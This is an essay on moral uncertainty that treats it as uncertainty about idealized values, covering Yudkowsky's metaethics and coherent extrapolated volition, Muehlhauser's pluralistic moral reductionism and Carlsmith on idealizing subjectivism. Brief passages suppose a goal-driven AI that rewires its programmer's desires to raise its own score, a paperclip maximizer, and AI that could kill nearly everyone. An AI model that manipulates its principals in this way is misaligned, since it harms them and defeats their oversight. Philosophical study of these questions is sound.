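# Moral uncertainty as uncertainty about idealized values: Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Carlsmith

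## What moral uncertainty is about on Yudkowsky's account

Moral uncertainty is being unsure what is right or valuable even when one knows the ordinary facts. A person can know how a farm keeps its hens, and as much as anyone knows about what hens feel, and still wonder whether their suffering matters morally, or how much. What this person is unsure about depends on what moral claims are about, which people have argued over since antiquity. Sextus Empiricus noticed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that it is tempting to read this as an argument against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

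Robust moral realism is a strong form of that view. It holds that moral facts exist independently of what anyone values and are something over and above the natural world. For a robust realist, doubt about how much hens matter is doubt about a fact, even if there is no way to check it. Here, "moral anti-realism" means the denial of robust realism, though some people who deny it still call themselves realists in a weaker sense. Anti-realists have a harder time explaining the doubt, because they have to say what someone is unsure of if the importance of hens is not a fact apart from what people value.

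Many writers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, are anti-realists in this sense but still think they can get moral questions wrong. They usually explain that a morally uncertain person is unsure about their own idealized values, meaning what they would value if they knew more and reflected better. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an influential version of this idea in a series of blog posts in summer 2008.

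An anti-realist could say more simply that the right thing is whatever one now wants. That leaves almost no room for error. Someone who doesn't care about hens would already have the right answer about them, and if they later came to care, they wouldn't be correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008) with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, and the other works out what it will itself display when those keys are pressed. Anything the second calculator displays is correct, just as anything one wants to do is right by the standard "Do whatever I want".

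He also had a practical worry about it. Suppose a programmer builds a powerful AI to do what the programmer wants, and the AI scores outcomes by multiplying the amount of a thing by how strongly the programmer wants it. Twenty units of something wanted at strength 1 score 20, and thirty units of something wanted at strength 2 score 60. The AI then gets the highest score by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms. People do not think that future is good, so they cannot be using "my wants are satisfied" as their standard. One reader objected that followers of ascetic philosophies deliberately train themselves to want cheap things. Another answered that ascetics change what they want as a means and leave their final ends alone, which is plausible but, as that reader admitted, very hard to test.

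### The computation behind the word "right"

Yudkowsky set out the theory in *The Meaning of Right*, published on 29 July 2008. It starts from the observation that value passes backward from an outcome to the acts that cause it. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child and a switch would stop it. If one should save the child, one should flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, one should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, one should press the button. Yudkowsky had spent years doubting nearly every moral belief he held, but he reports that it never occurred to him to doubt this. It is hard to make sense of a morality on which one should save the child but, other things equal, should not press the button. He thinks the same holds for moralities of duty, since anyone obliged to save the child is obliged to press the button.

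A simple planning program works the same way. It spreads a "reachable" label forward from the available actions and a "should" label back from the goal, and it has a plan when the labels meet. But something has to supply the first "should". Someone who keeps asking "why?" goes from the button to the string, the switch and the child, and then to "so that the child lives", after which they stop getting useful answers. Citing a general rule, such as that it is better for any child to live than to die, only raises the question of why the rule holds. Yet people still argue at this point, as they did about slavery, and many now think their ancestors made a mistake.

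Yudkowsky proposes that the first "should" comes from a computation that human brains perform. To show that a property can come from a computation and still be a matter of fact, he imagines people whose brains automatically sort any group of objects by its remainder on division by five. Without counting, they see a group of 17 objects as having the same look as a group of 2, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. They have a word for each of the five looks and perhaps no notion of division. If they suppose that the look is an extra physical ingredient, like electric charge, they are wrong. But if one of them reports that the 17 objects have the 2 look, the report is true, and a report of the 3 look would be false, whatever anybody thinks. They can even discover regularities, such as that any group whose size ends in 7 has the 2 look, since multiples of ten leave no remainder on division by five.

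On this view, rightness is a property of the same kind, and the procedure that yields it is very large. For a machine built only to save children, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". For a human, Yudkowsky says, the procedure starts with something like "Did everyone survive? How many people are happy?" and continues far beyond what anyone could write down. People use this procedure but can no more inspect it than list their own neurons. One reason he gives for thinking they have one is that even someone who claims to know nothing about morality will refuse to accept "do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of it, which requires some standard for refusing.

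Yudkowsky includes arguments that would sway a person who heard them in the computation. This part matters most for moral uncertainty because it lets someone regard their present values as an approximation to the values they would hold after hearing all the arguments, with the important qualification "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

### A pill that makes someone want to kill

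Yudkowsky holds that changing a human brain would not change what is right, even if a human brain supplies the standard. He relies on a distinction he had drawn a month earlier in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. In that essay's example, Fred paints magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off women, and he assumes that monsters find women attractive. "Attractive" can be read as a function of two things, an admirer and the one admired, or as a function of one thing, with the admirer fixed in advance. Programmers can similarly fix one input of "plus" at 2 to get a function that adds 2 to any number. Fred's function can be defined in terms of skin, curves and clothes, without mentioning Fred. Fred and the monster can then agree that a certain woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's.

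"Right" can be read as a two-place function, which takes a person and an act and returns a verdict by that person's standards at the time, or as a one-place function, which takes only the act. Yudkowsky holds that people mean a particular one-place function when they say "right".

If someone slips a man a pill that makes him want to kill people, the two readings give different verdicts. On the two-place reading, the drugged man is an input to the function, and killing comes out right. On the one-place reading, his new desires are not an input. The function evaluates the killing, and the deaths count against it as before, so it is still wrong. The man may well go on to kill, but then something other than morality is controlling what he does. The one-place reading fits how people judge the case beforehand, since hardly anyone thinks that a supply of such pills would make murder acceptable.

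The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky as holding that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He said that "should" means that X answers a fixed question about saving people, having more fun, gaining control over our lives and perhaps a thousand other things. Ord then asked what fixes the question, and gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would ever change what she values. Ord asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" in ordinary use refers to what that responsiveness would lead her to value, which may well be everyone's pleasure.

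So the two accounts agree about Mary. They disagree about the pill, at least if we apply Ord's formula to the man after he has swallowed it, because more information might not stop him from wanting to kill.

### Doubt, error and disagreement

On Yudkowsky's account, an anti-realist's moral uncertainty is partly empirical, such as not knowing what a hen feels, and partly logical, which means being unsure of the result of a computation that is already fully determined. His example in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (August 2008) is a rectangle of pebbles, 19 along one side and 103 along the other. Someone who has seen it can go home and work out, without observing anything further, that it holds 1,957 pebbles. People sometimes reach moral conclusions in the same way. A man sees someone whip a slave and gives it little thought, then goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place and decides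 that slavery is wrong.

Most real cases mix the two. Suppose someone counts 8 pebbles in a line, with more to go, and is then blindfolded and asked to estimate how many pebbles six such lines would hold. The total must be even and above 48. To get further, they need to learn the length of the line, which is a fact about the world, and then do a calculation. Someone wondering about hens likewise needs to learn what hens feel, and then work out what the person's own standards imply about a creature that feels it.

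The analogy with mathematics makes moral uncertainty look somewhat simpler than it is. Someone who is unsure of 19 × 103 or a distant digit of pi knows exactly which calculation would settle the matter, but a morally uncertain person does not. Which computation a brain runs is an empirical fact about that brain, and Yudkowsky says that its owner cannot print it out. The person is therefore unsure of the question as well as the answer, and even armchair reflection involves some guessing about what the question is.

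Moral error is then a gap between a person's judgment and the output of the computation they are trying to follow. If a cosmic ray strikes a calculator and it displays 1,959 for 19 × 103, the answer is wrong for the question its user had in mind, even though no law of physics has been broken. People can also err because they hold false beliefs about the facts, have never met the argument that would have moved them, or are under an influence they would disown. Yudkowsky imagines a man who has rejected his Christian upbringing but whose view of abortion is still influenced by it without his noticing. Yudkowsky thinks of a person's morality as closer to a short program with a long output than to a list of verdicts they could simply read off, which would leave no room for such errors. He mentions a machine with six states and two symbols that writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it halts.

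A reader of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* pointed out a disanalogy between arithmetic and morality. If ninety out of a hundred calculators agree on a wrong product, we can find the error by counting pebbles, but we can check a moral judgment only against other moral judgments. Agreement between people is still some evidence, but only to the extent that we already have reason to think they are working on the same problem.

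For Yudkowsky, moral progress is change that a person's own starting point allows. Each person begins with a question that includes a specification of how it may change. A change in their values is progress if it comes from an argument of a kind they already count as valid. If a hostile AI rewires their brain, they have been harmed, and something other than "should" now directs what they do. Ord pressed him on a sequence in which a person's first values approve of the second and the second approve of the third, but the first do not approve of the third. Yudkowsky answered "That's progress" and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization. This commits him to the view that a person can be repelled by the idealized version of their own values.

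Sorting good influences from bad ones also takes moral judgment. Yudkowsky counts learning a fact as legitimate and receiving a drug as illegitimate, and says this is a moral view. When a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts, Yudkowsky agreed and said he would sooner trust some AIs to give him drugs.

Disagreement between people works similarly. Bob says one should cut the blue wire to disarm a bomb, and Sally says the brown. One of them may have misapplied a shared standard or be wrong about the wiring. Or they may be using "should" for different standards, in which case their mistake is thinking they are discussing the same thing. The philosopher Richard Chappell worried that this view makes it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. If someone holds inconsistent moral beliefs and has become immune to argument, those beliefs would seem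 to be part of their true morality, which they are computing perfectly well. Yudkowsky can soften this worry, because a stubborn person may still be misapplying standards they hold. But this reply requires a fact about what those standards are that goes beyond everything the person could ever be brought to accept, and it is not obvious where that fact would come from.

### Whether this is relativism

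A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has its own computation, under which turning people into paperclips scores very well. One reader of *Morality as Fixed Computation* granted that the output of each such computation is objective, but complained that one computation is more correct than another only by the standards of those computations themselves. The reader thought this was moral relativism. A second reader agreed that people commonly call the position moral relativism, and gave its more technical name as moral anti-realism.

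Yudkowsky has a good reply on the narrow point. The relativist he has in mind says that killing would be right if we wanted to kill people, and the pill case shows that Yudkowsky says the opposite. The maximizer is not mistaken about what is right, because it is only trying to work out what leads to paperclips. Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "relativism".

However, "right" refers to this computation rather than the maximizer's because humans run this one. If maximizers had a word that played the same role in their planning, it would refer to paperclips, and neither humans nor maximizers could use a shared standard to show that the other was wrong.

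Yudkowsky accepts this, and had argued for it in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* in June 2008, on the grounds that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how that mind processes it. About two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim that all of them accept some argument has about that many chances to be false. He also gives a physical argument. If a transistor in one mind puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument, someone could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man under the transistor climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts.

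Yudkowsky adds that no argument about evidence persuades every reasoner either. After drawing four red balls and one white from a barrel, a reasoner who follows Laplace's rule of succession gives the next ball a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, of being red. Another reasoner, who follows the laws of probability just as faithfully but starts from different assumptions, gives 2/7. Few people conclude from this that beliefs about the barrel are mere opinion. Yudkowsky thinks that if the lack of a universally persuasive argument does not undermine science, it should not undermine morality.

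The comparison shows that no standard should be required to persuade every mind, but it does not give morality the outside check that predictions have. A mind with perverse assumptions about barrels will keep being surprised by the draws it is trying to predict, whereas a paperclip maximizer that turns a city into paperclips has not failed at anything it was trying to do. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit, telling readers who hoped for a morality binding on every mind that he cannot give it back to them.

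He is more hopeful about humans, citing the psychological unity of humankind and shared intuitions about symmetry and simplicity. In his example, three people who find a pie will all think of splitting it in thirds. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, Yudkowsky's response is that fairness is still a third each, not whatever everyone thinks is fair. He says that when two people argue about right and wrong, they are comparing approximations to what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those beliefs might be much closer together than the present quarrel suggests, though he adds, "Or it might not". A reader of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* asked why we should expect near-unanimity here when people differ in so many of their other preferences.

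### Whether the extrapolation is coherent

Chappell doubted that even one person's values extrapolate to a single result, which is a separate issue from whether different people's values overlap. He argued that the physical facts about a brain leave open which idealized computation it is performing, since that depends on how one abstracts and idealizes. And if there are several ways to correct Bob, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then hold against any further argument, it is unclear which conclusion is the true output of his morality. Chappell suspected that such cases are very common, and that if they are, there are probably no facts about what anyone's morality is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later raised a similar doubt about whether a determinate computation exists.

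Yudkowsky conceded much of this in the comments to *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He wrote that humans do not start out very coherent, and that hearing the same things in different orders might send a person into "distinct attractors". One therefore has to choose how to set up the extrapolation, and that choice is itself a moral judgment that others can challenge. One cannot use the extrapolated values to make the choice, because a definition that refers to itself in this way either never finishes or permits any result. His tentative remedy was to search through all the orders of argument together and see where the results agree. This is in keeping with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposes that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want after idealization, where those wants agree. A reader asked what counts as an argument in this search, and whether hitting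 someone with an iron rod would. If it did, the results would agree, but only because everyone would eventually be dead.

Yudkowsky thought that a person arguing with friends need not worry much about the order in which they hear valid arguments. That may be fair as practical advice, but it does not explain what the person's doubt is about. Suppose Mary would come to care about everyone's pleasure if she heard the arguments in one order, and would permanently care only about her own if she heard them in another. If nothing about Mary favours one order, there is no determined output for her to be uncertain about, so her doubt about whether she should care for other people is not logical uncertainty.

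## Stating the question and choosing an idealization

Mary's doubt may still have an answer if she can say more exactly what she is asking. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), the LessWrong writer Luke Muehlhauser argued that moral discussion should start there. His analogy is the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. We can give both answers without deciding which definition is correct. Muehlhauser treats "good" and "ought" the same way. He replaces the word with whatever the speaker means by it, then answers the resulting factual question.

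Muehlhauser illustrates this with imagined conversations. The neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the Northern European welfare state is better, and by "better" he means tending to maximize the well-being of conscious creatures. Muehlhauser says the evidence favours the welfare state in that sense. The philosopher Peter Railton asks whether capitalism is the best economic system. By "best" he means, roughly, what a fully informed and perfectly rational agent would approve of when asking how to produce the most non-moral good, counting everyone's interests equally. Muehlhauser answers that, on the evidence he knows, such an agent would not approve of capitalism. The theologian William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". Muehlhauser replies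 that there are no gods, so Craig's definition doesn't refer to anything real.

A definition can therefore fail, but more than one can succeed, which makes the view hard to classify. Muehlhauser counts it as realist in the sense that, once Harris has said what he means, there are facts about morality that don't depend on opinion. If the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed everyone into approving of torture, torture still would not have increased well-being. The view is anti-realist in the sense that there is no one true theory of morality, because people use moral words for different sets of natural facts. Muehlhauser calls it "a robust form of moral 'realism'" in the first sense, but it is not robust realism as defined earlier. He doesn't think the label matters much. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1989 that when nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", whether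 to say that values exist is mainly a matter of temperament.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, one can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. Muehlhauser thinks this question is out of place when a speaker has stipulated a meaning of "good" for a discussion. He agrees that the question feels open when people use "good" in its ordinary sense. Following Yudkowsky, he thinks it feels open because the ordinary sense is an enormous function whose structure nobody can see.

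### When the speaker has no definition

Muehlhauser calls the procedure in these conversations "austere metaethics". It only works for someone who can supply a definition. He imagines a woman named Alex who asks how to do what is right and, when pressed, admits she isn't sure what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist tells her she hasn't asked a coherent question. An "empathic" metaethicist would help her work out which processes in her mind produced the question, and then answer it.

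Moral uncertainty is mostly a matter for empathic metaethics. Someone who wonders about hens and has adopted Harris's definition has only factual questions left, such as what hens feel and what would make them feel better. But people who wonder about hens are often also wondering whether well-being is the right thing to look at, and the austere procedure can't address that doubt. Muehlhauser thinks the extra work is worth doing for moral words, though not for "sound", because moral words are about what we want, and we often don't know what that is.

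Will Sawin objected in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (June 2011) that people who define "should" differently still disagree about what matters. Suppose Ann uses "should" for whatever produces the most well-being, and Ben uses it for whatever respects people's rights. They agree that closing a certain farm by force would increase well-being and violate the owner's rights. "We should close the farm" is then true in Ann's sense and false in Ben's, and under the austere procedure they have nothing left to argue about. But they still have to decide whether to close the farm, and each thinks the other is missing something.

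One reader of *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* made the related complaint that people often change each other's minds about morality without defining their terms, as many did about slavery in the 19th century and official racism in 20th-century America. Another reader suggested that such arguments work where people's values overlap. For example, opponents of abortion often argue that an embryo is a distinct human organism. This argument can persuade someone who already values every human organism highly, but not someone who cares about sentience instead.

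Muehlhauser answers that the definition a person states may not match the meaning they intend, and that they can't find this meaning by introspection. He suspects that stated definitions never match intended meanings. On this view, Ann's and Ben's definitions don't capture what they are arguing about. He adds that whatever they do intend refers either to something in the world of mathematics and physics or to nothing.

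This seems right, but it means that the austere procedure doesn't resolve Ann and Ben's dispute. It also doesn't show whether they intend the same thing. If they do, at least one of them is mistaken; otherwise, their aims conflict and neither needs to be wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that humans share a single concept of morality, so he can't assume that a better understanding of "should" would lead Ann and Ben to agree.

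### The account Muehlhauser eventually gave

Muehlhauser never wrote his promised series of posts on empathic metaethics, but he published a short substitute, *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics* (2017), adapted from a report for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project. There he says that when he makes a moral judgment, he is forecasting what his values would be if he went through a certain idealization procedure, rather than perceiving an objective truth or just expressing his present feelings.

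Muehlhauser tries to make the procedure concrete so that he treats the exercise as a real forecast rather than a chance to tell a flattering story. He imagines that someone scans his brain, runs it as a computer program, and makes thousands of copies. Some copies share a virtual world and others live in isolation. They collect arguments and evidence, have different experiences in different orders, and talk with people whose values differ from his. They run thousands of times faster than a biological brain, so they have a very long time to do this. At the end they discuss which values seem best and advise the original Muehlhauser, who is free to reject their advice.

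Muehlhauser treats his present intuitions as noisy evidence about the result, because they come partly from his moral principles and partly from "error processes", such as a disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse. A moral theory that fits every intuition may go wrong in the same way as a curve drawn through every data point, which usually predicts badly because some of the scatter is measurement error. He also looks at how his values have already changed. As he learned more and heard more arguments, he came to care about people across more of the world and about more kinds of animals. He warns that such changes have many causes and may be weak evidence about where further learning would lead.

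He would also make forecasts he can check, such as what he will think about a given case in two months. This is good practice, but two months of ordinary life can't test a forecast of what thousands of copies would think after ages of reflection. The varied orders of experience are relevant to Mary's problem, since they would show whether the order matters. But if her copies split between caring about everyone's pleasure and caring only about her own, she would still have to choose between their recommendations herself.

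### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had defined value by reference to an idealized person, in what they call ideal-advisor theories, long before LessWrong took up the idea. In Railton's version, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The definition uses "want" twice because what the informed self wants for itself may not be good for the actual person. For example, a fully informed version of someone might long to work on a mathematical problem that the actual person can't understand. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want for the uninformed one.

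Lewis proposed that values are whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By ideal conditions he chiefly meant imagining the thing in question as fully as possible. Michael Smith held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. He expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires, whereas Lewis allowed that different populations might not.

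Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) belongs to this family, but Yudkowsky designed it for an AI to compute, so he had to say more about the procedure. Asked how the extrapolation works, he described an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would estimate what the person would believe if it gave them new knowledge, had them think for a year, and then let them grow up for fifty more years.

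### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with another man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and guesses it is in box A, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is to have box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

We can describe what went wrong in several ways: Fred wanted the diamond, he would have chosen B if he had known the facts, and he will later wish he had chosen B. These descriptions all imply that B was the better choice, but they can have different implications in other cases. For example, a drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would remove his regret without giving him what he wanted. So it matters which description an idealization generalizes.

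"Knew more", the first clause in Yudkowsky's formula, covers Fred's ignorance about the boxes. The clause is hard to object to when a person lacks one plain fact and will readily accept the correction. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would probably write different AIs depending on chance events along the way, and that today's Fred might not recognize any of the men he could become. Telling an AI to work out what Fred would want if he "knew more" doesn't settle what he should learn or in what order.

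"Thought faster" adds time to reason, and Yudkowsky stretches the clause to cover thinking smarter as well. Fred might currently want to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would find and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Extra time to plan is easy to accept because Fred still wants the banana. But extra intelligence might change what he wants, and the further his mind gets from its present state, the less clear it is why he should defer to it.

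The third clause, "were more the people we wished we were", extends the idealization from knowledge and reasoning to character. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that the stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Without the third clause, the murder might be included, because a better-informed and cleverer Fred could still hate Steve.

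The example is persuasive partly because Fred's ideal is kinder than his impulse. Someone else might be kind by impulse and wish to be more ruthless, and the clause as written would make that person's volition worse by most people's standards. The clause also has to avoid circularity, since a person's wishes about who to be may need improving too.

Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because he wants the extrapolation to cover people's effects on each other, not just what each of us would become "alone in a padded cell". People learn from argument and company, and he hopes that social life will contribute to niceness. But company also produces conformity and fashion. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show, but the AI would then need some way to judge which influences improve people. Muehlhauser's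 exercise puts some copies in company and others in isolation, which would at least show how much the result depends on company.

Under the formula, the extrapolation itself should also proceed as we wish. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire to count toward it. It could also rewrite its own method if people would want it to.

### Spread, muddle and distance

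Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he expected to replace with something more elegant. "Spread" is how unpredictable or random the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you won't want the banana if you get it but will complain that you wanted it if you don't.

"Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance result once someone explained it. A medium-distance result would become obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance result would be incomprehensible to you. Yudkowsky thinks that humans helping each other should usually stop at short distance, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.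 On this view, if Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision.

These measures are also useful for one person's moral uncertainty, but spread combines sources of uncertainty that we need to distinguish. The 30% chance might reflect a fact that the AI doesn't know, a calculation too long to carry out, or real randomness. If the calculation is too long, there is still an answer for Mary to be unsure of, but there might not be one if the result depends on the order of arguments. The two cases could look the same to someone estimating the spread.

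### What "coherent" requires of the AI

In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that the word "coherent" describes a restriction on the AI, which should act only on the parts of the extrapolation that cohere. The word is not a prediction that human values will turn out to agree. Where people could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the decision to them. For example, it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it should not intervene on pizza toppings if people would still differ about them.

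In 2004 Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement to counter it. A weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation's results were too chaotic, the AI should stop safely or call a programmer rather than guess.

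Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this before publishing it. CEV was meant to be an initial procedure for finding out what people want, and they might want to replace it with something quite different. Rules that always require broad compromise could make a bad starting point too hard to replace. He decided that these rules described a pleasant society to live in and might not belong in the initial procedure. He wrote "This essay is already obsolete!" in this context, but some readers have taken it to mean that he abandoned CEV.

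### Humanity's volition and one person's doubt

Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a goal for an AI acting on behalf of everyone, though people sometimes use the term loosely for one person's idealized values. Its output would not necessarily resolve anyone's moral uncertainty. When asked whether he proposed it because his moral philosophy equated what he wanted with what everyone else wanted, Yudkowsky said no. He said he had his own moral philosophy, and that implementing CEV was "just my attempt not to be a jerk". He added that he was under no obligation to move his opinions toward the result if he disagreed with it.

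Suppose that 90% of people, however well we extrapolated them, would approve of a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Someone in the other 10% would learn something disturbing about humanity and have a reason to check whether they had missed an argument. But the majority's approval would not by itself show that the slavery was acceptable, or that this person's own idealized self would accept it.

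Serving everyone also raises questions that Mary doesn't face, such as whose volitions should count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article that Yudkowsky edited, starts from all living humans. It argues that people can easily agree on this group, and that the group can decide to give weight to animals or the dead if its members would want that on reflection. A commenter doubted that equal weight for the living is the obvious choice, since others could as reasonably propose counting every human who has ever lived, or weighting people by their current influence. The commenter added that giving researchers and investors much less influence than they now have would be a strange way to avoid a conflict with them.

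Consulting an extrapolation also differs from doing the reflecting oneself. Yudkowsky describes his own moral thinking as "chipping away at the question", and says he wants the AI to extrapolate this. If people settled every moral question by consulting their extrapolated volitions, the AI would have no other reasoning to extrapolate. Mary can say that her doubt is about her idealized values, but to make progress on it she still has to think about pleasure and other people.

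### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky still regards CEV as the ideal goal for a very advanced AI if its makers are extremely confident they can give an AI complicated goals, but he does not recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital suggests that the first powerful AI should carry out a limited task, and that its makers could agree in advance to try CEV later. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls alignment lethally difficult, meaning that with present techniques we are not on course to build a powerful AI that refrains from killing nearly everyone. He stresses that he isn't talking about matching human values exactly.

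The details could easily go wrong. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article about a flaw Thomas Cederborg had pointed out in one way of combining people's volitions, a negotiation in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, then the expected value of failed talks for the other 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

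For a single person, the Arbital article uses a shorter idealization than the 2004 formula: what someone would want if they knew every fact, had heard every argument, and had full self-knowledge and self-control. This drops the explicit requirement to grow up with other people, and replaces the appeal to who we wish we were with something that sounds more neutral. But the article admits that even "know more" seems value-laden, and that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Fred's hatred of Steve and his belief that hatred is no reason to kill are both parts of Fred, so a procedure that gives control to the belief already favors one part of him over the other.

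## Whether any idealization can be singled out as the right one

Anyone who lets Fred's belief override his hatred needs a reason to rank the belief above the hatred. Carlsmith (2021) looked for such reasons in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* and came to doubt that anything singles out one idealization as correct, unless one makes strong assumptions about where reflection leads. He was examining a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which had been roughly his own best guess. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealization procedure. Depending on the version, these attitudes could be desires, judgments, commitments or plans. Roughly, something is valuable relative to a person if it gives that person reasons to act.

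The definition needs the words "and because". Suppose robust realism is true, and it is a fact that the welfare of hens has value. Someone who knew every fact would know this one, and might always come to care about hens as a result. The "if and only if" would then hold, but the person would be recognizing a value that was already there. An idealizing subjectivist would instead say that the welfare of hens has value relative to this person because their idealized self cares about it. Even if every idealized person cared about it, the view would still be subjectivist as long as their caring explained the value.

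### What attracts Carlsmith to the view

The view is appealing partly because it doesn't require robust realism. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith imagines a robot whose only goal is to follow a ranking of possible worlds in an envelope buried inside Mount Everest. If the robot learns that there is no envelope, it has no basis for deciding what to do. Carlsmith doubts that he is like this. He expects that if he knew for certain that robust realism was false, and he and a friend came across a deer struggling in barbed wire, they would free it without feeling at a loss. This seems right, but it only shows that people would go on caring about things and doesn't explain how they could care about the wrong things.

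Idealization is supposed to explain how people's present attitudes can be in error, and Carlsmith gives eight cases in which they seem to be. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no experiences. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Giovanni thinks that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. If he had to drop one of these beliefs, he would drop the last. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't.

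Alfred is wrong about how to get what he wants, but the others are not. Denny already has the relevant numbers, and we can call the piano a mistake only if we decide that he should trust vivid imagination over his present frame of mind. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether too much of idealizing subjectivism's appeal comes from people confusing it with the familiar practice of correcting errors like Alfred's.

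### Discovering values or producing them

Clippy is a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into the part of its code that sets its goal. We can make Clippy smarter and better informed while checking that it still wants paperclips, and we can learn what the original Clippy values by reading the code, without consulting the smarter version. Carlsmith assumes that humans have nothing like this to read, though he grants that someone might dispute this. Their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are a tangle, and idealization is supposed to turn it into something that can play the role of Clippy's goal. On this view, a person's values are whatever the right procedure produces, so nobody can object to a procedure on the grounds that it changes those values.

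David Enoch, a robust realist, had made a related objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a dying battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to idealize someone's desires if desires are a means of detecting values that exist independently of them, but subjectivists deny that such values exist. They could go by people's actual desires, which fits the spirit of subjectivism but gives bad answers. Idealized desires may give better answers, but Enoch thinks it is ad hoc to choose them for that reason. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary notion of value.

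Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gave a reason to idealize that he thinks a subjectivist can accept, at least for questions about what is good for a person. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. More information lets her respond to the marriage as it would really be. Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester cleanses the person's palate between flavors and varies the order, without needing any opinion about which flavor should win.

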